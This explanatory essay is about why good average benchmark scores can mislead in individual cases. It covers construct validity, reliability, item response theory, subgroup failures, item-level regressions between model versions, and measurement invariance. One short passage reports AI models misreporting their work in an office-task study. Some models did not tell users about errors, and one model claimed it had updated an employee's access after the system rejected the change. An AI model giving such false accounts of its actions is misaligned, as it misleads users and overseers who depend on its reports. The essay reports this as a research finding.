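# Population-level validation versus per-case validity in AI evaluations

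## What an evaluation score claims, and about what

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer, researcher or regulator runs on an AI model to learn what it can do or how it behaves. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks (the items) with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark usually produces one number, such as the percentage of items the model passed. Companies publish these numbers when they release a model, and customers and officials rely on them when deciding where to use it.

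An evaluation score can be sound on average and still be misleading in a particular case. Population-level validation is evidence that a score is accurate or predictive on average over a stated set of models, items or uses. Per-case validity means that the conclusion someone draws from the score is right for a particular deployment, user, task or transcript. Psychologists and educational testers encountered the same problem with human test-takers long ago, and most of the concepts for discussing it come from them.

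AI developers have adopted the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest, as a benchmark. Students take it without a calculator, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that results on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, which language models of the time struggled with. Suppose that a model solves 90% of AIME problems and would solve 90% of any fresh set. A quantity surveyor then gives it problems of the same logical difficulty, but with eight-digit figures and no calculator. The model may fail on far more than 10% of these. The 90% score is correct for AIME-like problems but a bad forecast for this user, and testing the model on another thousand AIME problems would not reveal the difference.

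### Models, items and uses

An evaluator can validate a score over three different populations, and a "case" is something different in each.

A case can be a single model. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. If two benchmarks rank models in much the same order, a buyer can use the cheaper one to narrow down the candidates. But even when the rankings correlate strongly across 53 models, a model can rank near the top on one benchmark and halfway down on the other, and that may be the model the buyer is about to purchase.

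When the population consists of items, a case is a single item, and the evaluator treats the benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, mentions a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Its score is 86%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so if the 500 questions are a random draw, the model would very probably pass between 83% and 89% of the whole pool. For a single item, the evaluator is interested in the pass probability, the chance that the model succeeds on that item when run again, which can be far from 86%.

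A model's uses are the deployments, users and conversations in which people will rely on it. A case is one of these, such as a hospital's installation, a customer or a transcript. Evidence about uses has to come from observing them, for example by checking whether coding assistants that score higher are also more helpful to programmers over the following months. This evidence is harder to collect than benchmark scores.

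Evidence about one population does not carry over to another. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces the error in the 86% score but provides no new evidence about the hospital. Stanford AIMS Lab makes a related distinction between generalising from a sample of items to more items of the same kind, the sense familiar from machine learning, and generalising from the items to the property people care about. A more precise estimate does not help if the second generalisation fails.

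### Four accounts of construct validity

That property might be reasoning ability, coding skill or harmlessness. Psychologists call it a construct, meaning an unobserved property that a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the question of whether the test does measure it, and psychologists have disagreed for seventy years about what construct validity requires.

The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that began work in 1950, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave it its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They had in mind tests with no agreed standard to check scores against. An anxiety score, for example, cannot be compared directly with a person's anxiety. A tester can instead write down the laws, strict or statistical, that relate the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe, and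 then check whether the scores fit those laws. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of laws a nomological network.

Their example is an imaginary Test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Test X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. A measure of ambition should correlate with those last two, so the results favor the anxiety interpretation. That interpretation needs both the correlations that the theory predicts and the absence of correlations that it does not predict.

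For a single person, the network mostly gives a probability, since most of its laws are statistical. A case that contradicts the score does not necessarily count against the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a child with an IQ of 135 whose three teachers complain of stupidity. They would keep the score and look for other factors, such as personality or study habits, that hold back the child's work or colour the teachers' judgment. That is reasonable for an IQ test, which has decades of evidence behind it. A new AI benchmark has very little network around it, so judgments that contradict its score may well be right. Cronbach and Meehl allow an unproven test to be used at best as a source of suggestions about individuals, which other evidence must then confirm.

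*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restates the unified view of validity that Messick advanced in 1989. This view combines the separate kinds of validity that earlier writers had listed into a single judgment of how far evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take based on it. The judgment also covers social consequences. On this view, validity is a property of the score's meaning, and researchers have to investigate whether that meaning holds from one person or setting to the next.

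This account comes closest to a theory of individual cases, because Messick described how the same test can work for one person and fail for another. A test may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), as AIME leaves out heavy arithmetic, or something outside the construct may raise or lower scores (construct-irrelevant variance). A test of subject knowledge written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that are "invalidly low", in Messick's phrase, but works well for fluent readers. Even then, the poor reader's low score is a fair forecast if the tester's only intended use is to predict success in a job that also demands reading.

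Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that testers validate an interpretation and a use, never the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In AI evaluation, "This model will cope with this hospital's discharge letters" is an interpretation, and it needs its own chain of inferences from the test score to the model's performance at that hospital. Evidence that one model beats another on medical questions supports at most part of that chain.

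Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought the discussion of validity had neglected the main question. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and moves the mercury, regardless of how anyone uses the reading.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the usual models of test scores, which describe differences between people, can support causal claims about those differences. Although causes act in particular cases, such a model does not show that the same relation operates inside any one person. A researcher who wants to claim that must build the individual's own processes into the model.

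Stanford AIMS Lab defines validity by the causal account and establishes it by gathering evidence, as Messick proposed, because scores alone are not enough to identify their causes. For example, if four items fall into two correlated pairs, the cause may be two related abilities, or one general ability plus something specific to each pair. Both theories can imply exactly the same correlations.

### The case for networks in AI

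In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues, largely by elimination, that researchers on large language models (LLMs) should return to the 1955 account. The causal account requires reasoning to exist as an attribute inside the model, and it is unclear what that attribute would be beyond a pattern of behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who look for the mechanisms inside models, have so far linked circuits mainly to narrow things like addition or a particular place. A defender of the causal account could reply that attributing capabilities to LLMs is illegitimate, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because such attributions are useful for predicting what models do. The defender could instead identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But good performance on reasoning tasks does not cause good performance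 on theory-of-mind tasks. The two are only correlated, and a theory of such correlations is a nomological network.

The objection to Messick and Kane is instead that their approach tells researchers how to defend a conclusion drawn from a score but offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben reads Kane as conceding that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

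Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw the network before they write any test items, starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. This theory places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the task scores into a weighted capability score, and then check the correlations across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence scores. Borsboom has long objected that few psychological terms have a network detailed enough to define them. Freiesleben answers that psychologists struggle to put the same people through dozens of tests, whereas anyone can run another benchmark on the same LLM.

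The proposal is a good answer and would do a lot to clarify what "reasoning" means on a leaderboard, but it helps less when someone has one model to judge. The correlations that define the word hold across a population of models, and they come from a theory of human beings. Freiesleben discusses an LLM that scores extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. In the network, this counts as a conflict between theory and data, and someone must then decide whether the benchmark, the theory or both are wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

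### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which scores repeat. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions. It defines reliability as the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores.

Reliability is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores, so it depends on the group of models tested as well as on the test. Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. In a group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. In a group of close rivals whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2, it is 4/8, or 0.50. The uncertainty about any one model's score is the same 2 points in both groups.

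Scores that are mostly noise support no conclusion, so some reliability is necessary, but it is not sufficient. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a hypothetical coding benchmark that gives perfectly consistent scores but takes its items from a popular tutorial website. The top-scoring models are those whose training data included the site. Rerunning the benchmark would put the same models on top, but only because they had memorised the solutions.

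High consistency can be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl cite a test of data interpretation on which scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. This tendency makes scores more consistent but less valid. Agreement among items is evidence for a test's validity only where the theory of the construct predicts it.

### Item response theory

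A percentage score treats every item alike. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the chance of passing an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the test-taker has an ability θ and the item has a difficulty b on the same scale:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Only the difference between the two matters. For ability 1 and difficulty 0, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives a pass probability of 73%. Where ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%, and for the same test-taker on an item of difficulty 3 it drops to 12%. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance climbs with ability:

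P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The 73% becomes 88% when a is 2 and 62% when a is 0.5. The higher an item's discrimination, the more sharply it separates test-takers just above its difficulty from those just below it.

IRT thus turns an overall score into a forecast for one item, but the 73% could mean two things. It could be the model's own pass probability, so that about 73 of a hundred runs of this model on this item would pass. Or it could be a frequency among test-takers, so that about 73 of every hundred models with ability 1 pass. One attempt per model isn't enough to tell which is correct. If 73 of the hundred models pass the item on every run and the other 27 fail it on every run, the formula fits the group perfectly but gives the wrong pass probability for every model in it.

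### How current benchmarks fare

Bean and colleagues conducted the largest survey of how benchmark designers handle these matters. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out clearly irrelevant articles, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers picked 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers recorded the phenomenon (their word for the construct) each benchmark was meant to measure, the task that stood in for it, how the answers were scored, and what the designers claimed based on the results. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the score is the share of exact matches.

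Of the articles, 78.2% define the phenomenon they aim to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, often including those for alignment targets such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the articles therefore give a definition that is widely agreed.

The choice of items is a weaker point. Readily available datasets supplied all the items for 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items for another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, although error bars like the 83% to 89% above assume a random draw. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

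The articles offer even less evidence about uses. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks consist of complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compare their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Although 53.4% offer evidence of construct validity, that category includes articles that only suggest their design captures what users want.

These percentages are approximate. When second reviewers coded 46 of the articles again, agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

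Desai and colleagues looked at the scores instead of the articles, and in effect ran the check that the 1955 account calls for. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank models alike (convergent validity), and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats both conditions as necessary for predicting from a score how an LLM will do on new, related tasks.

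After dropping eight benchmarks with saturated scores or formatting trouble, Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks agree with one another but do not distinguish between the abilities they are meant to measure. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. A Rasch-type analysis of single items also found that one shared ability predicted passes and failures on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark nearly as well as two separate abilities did. However, the study did not remove the effect of general ability, which could by itself make reasoning and knowledge look alike. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed weakly or not at all. Desai and colleagues stress that this need not mean the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated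 parts. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, but its accuracy score tracks scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A single answer of "John" may reflect a stereotype or bad reasoning, and the benchmark scores it as the same error either way.

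## How a good average can hide bad cases

Even a test that measures the right construct usually reports its results as an average, and an average can stay high while some cases go badly. Suppose that a bank's chatbot receives two kinds of request. Ordinary requests make up 95% of the traffic, and the chatbot answers 98% of them correctly. The remaining 5% concern joint accounts, and it answers only 58% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is a weighted sum:

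0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 58% = 93.1% + 2.9% = 96%

The 96% average is accurate, and it is the right figure for a manager estimating next month's complaints. But for a couple asking about their joint account, the failure rate is 42%, about ten times the average of 4%.

### What an average rules out

A low overall failure rate limits how badly a model can do on any large part of its work. If the overall failure rate is p, a group of cases with share w and failure rate f contributes w × f to p. The other cases cannot contribute less than zero, so w × f is at most p, and f is at most p/w. When p is 4%, a group that makes up half the traffic can fail at most 8% of the time. A group with a tenth of the traffic can fail up to 40% of the time, and one with a twentieth up to 80%, so the joint accounts fail only about half as often as the average allows. For a group with a share of 4% or less, the average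 sets no limit. If all customers write equally often, the chatbot could fail every request from one customer in 25 and still score 96%.

A second limit applies to individual cases and doesn't require sorting them into groups. Each case has its own failure rate, which is one minus its pass probability. If a share s of the cases have a failure rate of at least t, those cases alone contribute at least s × t to the average failure rate p. So s is at most p/t, a result known as Markov's inequality. When p is 4%, at most 8% of cases can have a failure rate of 50% or more, and at most 4% can fail every time. But as many as 40% of cases could have a failure rate of 10%.

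Both limits apply to the mix of cases behind the average, and a different mix in deployment gives a different p. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes one task 20% of the time and another 80% of the time. The same agent averages 35% if three in four requests are for the first task, and 65% if three in four are for the second.

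### Groups with and without labels

Testers who have recorded each case's type can fix this by reporting results for each type separately. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) does this for Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 office tasks from five business areas. A simulated user chats with the model, which can look up and change records in a mock company system, and a run passes only if every check on the outcome succeeds. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall pass rate at 66.5%, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 65.4%. On travel bookings, however, GPT-5.4 passed 68.1% and Claude Opus 5 only 50.0%, so a hotel chain that chose between them by overall pass rate would have picked the weaker model for bookings. The older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32.1%, but passed 68.6% in retail and 8.3% in car insurance.

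Often nobody has labelled the subgroups on which a model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. For example, a "lung cancer" label covers both solid and subsolid tumours, whether near the centre of the lung or near its edge. A classifier can score well on the label as a whole while missing many tumours of one kind. The researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They looked for such subsets by adding the missing labels, searching the classifier's errors for patterns, and letting an algorithm group similar images.

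*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always line up with the information developers have about each image, so grouping images by that information can still miss them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a difficulty with grouping images by algorithm instead. Researchers usually cluster the images using the network's internal representation of them, but training pushes a network to discard nuisance details. If the failures depend on such a detail, such as a subtle difference in how a hospital takes its X-rays, the clusters may not reveal it.

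Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, applied the clustering idea to language benchmarks. Their measure, Harmony, is meant to show how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. They first group the items by how similarly the model spreads its predictions over possible answers, which gives between 2 and 20 clusters. Each cluster i has a share w of the items and an accuracy a, and μ is the overall accuracy. The calculation then has three steps:

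K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

m_i = w_i K_i / (w_1 K_1 + … + w_k K_k)

Harmony = −(m_1 log m_1 + … + m_k log m_k) / log k

The first step gives each cluster a value near 1 if its accuracy is close to the average and near 0 if it is far away. The spread of the accuracies sets the scale, b, for this distance. The second step multiplies each value by the cluster's size and rescales the results to sum to 1. The third step computes the entropy of these results, which is highest when they are all equal. Harmony runs from 0 to 1.

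Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, had so many biology items that they outweighed geography, physics and chemistry. The team then deleted near-duplicate items, removing more from the benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy hardly changed on the high-Harmony benchmarks but changed significantly on the low-Harmony ones, so the original scores on the latter had depended on which topics had the most items. Larger models did not consistently perform more evenly across topics, as Harmony rose with size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in the Qwen and Llama families. When OLMo 2 models trained for longer, Harmony fell and then rose while average accuracy hardly changed.

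Harmony is useful for flagging a lopsided benchmark, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has a weak area, because it mixes unequal cluster sizes with unequal accuracy. The bank chatbot's two kinds of request give a Harmony of 0.08, but the 95-to-5 split alone would give 0.29 even if the chatbot were equally accurate on both. The formula can also miss a large gap. If two clusters of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 50%, both are 20 points from the average of 70%, so they count equally and Harmony is a perfect 1. Someone who cares about one subdomain needs to know its accuracy and how many items were used to measure it.

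### Always right on some items, or sometimes right on all

An average can also hide how consistently a model passes each item. Suppose Model A passes the same 80% of items on every run and always fails the other 20%, while Model B has an 80% chance of passing each item on any run. If a tester runs each item once, both models score about 80%.

One run per item cannot distinguish Model A from Model B. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. All of it comes from differences between items for Model A and from chance between runs for Model B, but a single run shows only the total. A second run of the same items reveals the difference, because Model A repeats every result while Model B gives a different result on about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the items.

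The two models are very different for a user with one recurring task. With Model A, the task either always succeeds or always fails, so retrying doesn't help. With Model B, one retry cuts the failure rate from 20% to 4%, but the chance of 20 successes in a row is only about 1%. Testers measure this difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For Model A, both are 80% for any k. For Model B, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports both measures for 500 tasks run 10 times each.

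Li and colleagues ran every Thinkingbox task 20 times per model. Two models had similar overall pass rates, 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 57.4% for Kimi-K3, but GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent on individual tasks. It succeeded all 20 times on 231 of the 507 tasks and never on 147, which leaves 129 with mixed results. Kimi-K3 succeeded every time on 68 tasks and never on 31, leaving 408 mixed. A company that can test its own task in advance might prefer GPT-6 Astra, because it will probably learn quickly whether the model can do that task. Kimi-K3 suits someone who can check each result and try again.

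Retrying helps only users who know that a run failed, and failures can be hard to notice. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 67% of them, the model had changed some records, ended the conversation normally and received no explicit error from its last tool call. In other runs, the error was explicit, but the model didn't tell the user. For example, a simulated employee asked for write access to an admin panel, the system rejected the change, and the model replied that it had updated his access.

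Even 20 runs leave some doubt about a single task. A model with an 86% chance of passing each run would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time, so some of the 231 tasks that GPT-6 Astra passed every time probably have a true pass probability below 100%. More runs would settle that, but improving the estimate for the wider population of tasks mainly requires new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average pass rate of 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3 points because there are only 20 tasks.

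### When a new version replaces an old one

Repeated runs also show how a model upgrade affects individual items. Companies have to upgrade regularly because vendors retire old models, and they usually compare the models' average scores. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured the changes that those averages hide in three upgrades: from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. The study used 500 items from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and all 300 from IFBench (following detailed instructions). Each model answered each item 50 times under the same settings, for a total of 135,000 responses.

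Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably changed only if it met two conditions. First, the two versions' pass counts had to differ significantly on Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the version made no difference. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, they applied a correction designed to keep these to 5% of the flagged changes. Second, the observed pass rate had to shift by at least 20 percentage points. A fall from 45 passes out of 50 to 25 out of 50 would meet both conditions. They called an item practically equivalent if the data could rule out a shift of 20 points in either direction, and classed the rest as inconclusive.

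They then checked how often the whole procedure would flag items by chance. For each item they pooled the 100 results from the two versions, shuffled the version labels and reran the classification, repeating this 1,000 times. For every upgrade and benchmark, the procedure flagged no items in at least 95% of the shuffles. With the real labels, it flagged between 12% and 24% of items.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically equivalent |
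|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% |
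| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. The average rose most on Omni-MATH, by 7.3 points, but 6 out of 100 items got reliably worse. On IFBench, the same upgrade raised the average by only 1.9 points, with 11.3% of items improving and 8.3% getting worse.

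The usual practice of running each item once would have missed most of these regressions. Xu and Wu drew one run per item at random from each version and looked for items that went from right to wrong. This check caught only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions in the table. It also flagged 88 items that had not reliably got worse, about half of the items it flagged.

The scoring rule also affects the average. IFBench has a strict scorer and a loose one, which ignores certain surface differences in format. Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring. Sol was following the instructions about as well as GPT-5.5 but breaking the exact format more often.

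Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models could do either better or worse. They excluded GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval because the three models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most of the items they tried. The share of changed items would presumably be lower on tasks the models find easy.

Smaller models show a similar pattern. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro items 10 times each and applied a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, with 11.0% of items reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse. The evidence of regression is weaker for Qwen, because shuffling the version labels could produce just as many items classed as worse.

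Further training can also raise a model's average while lowering its pass rate on some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on Thinkingbox-style tasks, which raised its average from 51.7% to 60.8%. The model's observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. But with 20 runs per task, only 164 of the 417 rises and falls were large enough to distinguish from run-to-run noise.

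### Whether the churn matters

Much of this churn is arguably harmless. Even models with equal scores fail on different items, and a customer with varied work benefits from a higher average whichever items changed. On the Omni-MATH figures, even a customer with a single task should expect to gain from moving to GPT-5.5 if nothing else is known about the task, because 17 items got reliably better for every 6 that got worse. But instead of relying on those odds, that customer can test the task directly by running it 50 times on each version, which costs little.

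The reply also works best if losses are scattered at random, because then everyone with varied work gets roughly the average gain. Cacioli found that losses clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics but better in law, psychology and economics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law but better in the other three. The clustering was statistically clear but weak, at 0.12 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In Xu and Wu's data, GPT-5.5 scored 3.2 points lower than GPT-5.4 on medical questions while the SuperGPQA average rose by 2.3, but there were only 57 medical questions. A physics tutor or a clinic has reason to check results in its own subject before upgrading, though neither study shows that whole professions routinely lose out.

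Some apparent churn is an artefact of chance. An item that passed 10 out of 10 runs partly by luck will tend to score lower next time even if the model hasn't changed. Consistent with this, Cacioli found that items near the top mostly fell and those near the bottom mostly rose. Chance is a much weaker explanation for Xu and Wu's results, because they used 50 runs and shuffled the labels.

Other changes are real but harmless to some users. The drop in Sol's strict IFBench score hardly matters to a person reading the answers, but it matters a great deal to a company whose software rejects any reply in the wrong format. Kane's point that testers validate a use applies here, because whether the drop is a fault depends on the use.

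A regression may also be easy to repair. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had AI judges rate emotional-support conversations on nine qualities, each from 1 to 10. One was restraint in giving advice to someone who mainly wants to be heard. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, this rating fell by 2.44 points, while the average of the nine fell by only 0.32. Instructing GPT-5 to listen, and not to advise unless asked, raised its restraint rating by 3.46 points, above GPT-4.1's usual level. Two other AI judges also found an improvement, but one about half as large. A counselling service that watched only the average would have had little reason to add this instruction.

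## Measurement invariance: whether a score means the same in every group

Splitting an average into groups is useful only if the groups' scores are comparable. Suppose models trained mainly on Chinese text score lower on an English-language reasoning benchmark than models trained mainly on English text. They may be worse at reasoning, or reason equally well and lose marks because of the wording. Psychologists faced the same problem when they gave one test to people of different sexes, ages and nationalities. They use the term "measurement invariance" for the property that makes such comparisons fair.

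Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, adopted Mellenbergh's definition of it. A test is measurement invariant if test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they are in. In symbols, with X for the scores and F for their distribution:

F(X | construct, group) = F(X | construct)

The vertical bar means "given". If an evaluator already knows how well a model reasons, learning which group the model belongs to should not change their forecast of its score. The groups' average scores may still differ, because the models in one group may reason better on average.

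Invariance always concerns a particular way of grouping. Meredith warns that a test may be invariant between men and women but not be invariant once each sex is divided by age. A benchmark could similarly be invariant between open-weight and proprietary models and still understate the ability of one model family. Groups can also be defined by conditions, such as language, prompt format, or whether the model is being tested or deployed.

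### The ladder of invariance

Comparing whole distributions is hard, so psychometricians usually check a series of simpler conditions, each stricter than the one before. They start from the factor model, which describes the score x on one item as

x = intercept + loading × construct + error

The construct has no natural units, so researchers often set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in one of the groups. The intercept is the expected score at construct level 0. The loading is how many points the expected score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the answer, and its variance is the residual variance.

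| Rung | What must be equal across groups | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | No scores yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other things in each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Group averages |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Chances that equally able individuals reach a cut-off |

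Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, each marked from 0 to 10, and every task has an intercept of 6 and a loading of 1 among English-trained models. If the tasks measure one ability in these models but two in Chinese-trained models, the structure differs and the two groups' totals are not comparable at all.

Now suppose that the structure is the same but the loading is only 0.5 for Chinese-trained models. If both groups have an average ability of 0, both average 6 marks per task, so the benchmark looks fair. But a Chinese-trained model with an ability of 2 scores 7 marks on average, while an equally able English-trained model scores 8. At an ability of −2, the Chinese-trained model averages 5 and the English-trained one 4. The benchmark underrates the best Chinese-trained models and overrates the worst, and these errors cancel in the group average. With equal loadings, a one-unit difference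 in ability produces the same difference in expected marks in both groups. As *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains, researchers can then compare how the construct varies with other measures in each group, but not yet its average level.

For averages, the intercepts must match too. Suppose that all loadings are 1, but the English wording costs Chinese-trained models 0.8 marks per task, so their intercept is 5.2. Two models with an ability of 1 can then expect different scores:

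English-trained: 6 + 1 × 1 = 7 marks per task, or 70 in total

Chinese-trained: 5.2 + 1 × 1 = 6.2 marks per task, or 62 in total

The models are equally able, and the wording accounts for the whole gap of 8 marks.

The last rung matters to anyone who picks individual models. Suppose intercepts and loadings are equal, but the error in the total has a standard deviation of 3 in one group and 6 in the other. Two models, one from each group, both have an ability of 1 and an expected score of 70. If a buyer accepts only models that score at least 75, and the errors are normally distributed, the model from the first group has about a 5% chance of acceptance and the other about 20%. Meredith considered such differences unfair in hiring and admissions, because equally qualified people would have unequal chances. Yet *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*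 reports that most studies skip this rung because it doesn't affect comparisons of the groups' average construct levels.

Most benchmark items are scored pass or fail, and on such items measurement error can also affect group averages. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance, usually thought to be enough for comparing group averages, is not always enough for these items. Suppose a model passes a task whenever its performance, including normally distributed error, exceeds a threshold one point below its expected performance. It will pass 84% of the time if the error has a standard deviation of 1, but only 69% if the standard deviation is 2. A group with noisier answers can therefore have a lower pass rate at the same ability.

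### From the score back to the individual

All of these forms of invariance concern the score to expect at a given construct level. Someone judging a single model knows its score and has to infer its construct level. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) calls the condition needed for this inference person comparison invariance. It holds when individuals with the same total score have the same expected construct level, whichever group they come from.

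Sočan shows that scalar invariance does not guarantee this. Let C be the ability that a total score would imply if there were no error. On the ten-task benchmark, a total of 80 gives C = (80 − 60)/10 = 2. The expected ability is then

expected ability = group average × (1 − ω) + ω × C

where ω (omega) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the construct. With an error standard deviation of 3, ω is 100/109, or 0.92, and with 6 it is 100/136, or 0.74. If both groups have an average ability of 0, a score of 80 points to an ability of 1.83 in the first group and 1.47 in the second. Part of a high score from the noisier group is probably luck.

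Strict invariance does not remove the problem either. If the error has a standard deviation of 6 in both groups but one group's average ability is −1, the expected ability at a score of 80 is 1.47 in the stronger group and 1.21 in the weaker one. Sočan notes that the gap is small when ω is high and similar in both groups, so a long, reliable test makes comparisons between individuals much less vulnerable to this problem.

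### How researchers test the rungs

Multi-group factor analysis tests the conditions in order. The researcher first fits the same structure to both groups but lets the loadings, intercepts and residual variances differ. If this model fits badly in either group, the later tests are pointless. Otherwise the researcher refits the model with equal loadings, then adds equal intercepts, and finally equal residual variances. An added restriction cannot bring the model closer to the data, so the researcher checks how much worse the fit becomes at each step.

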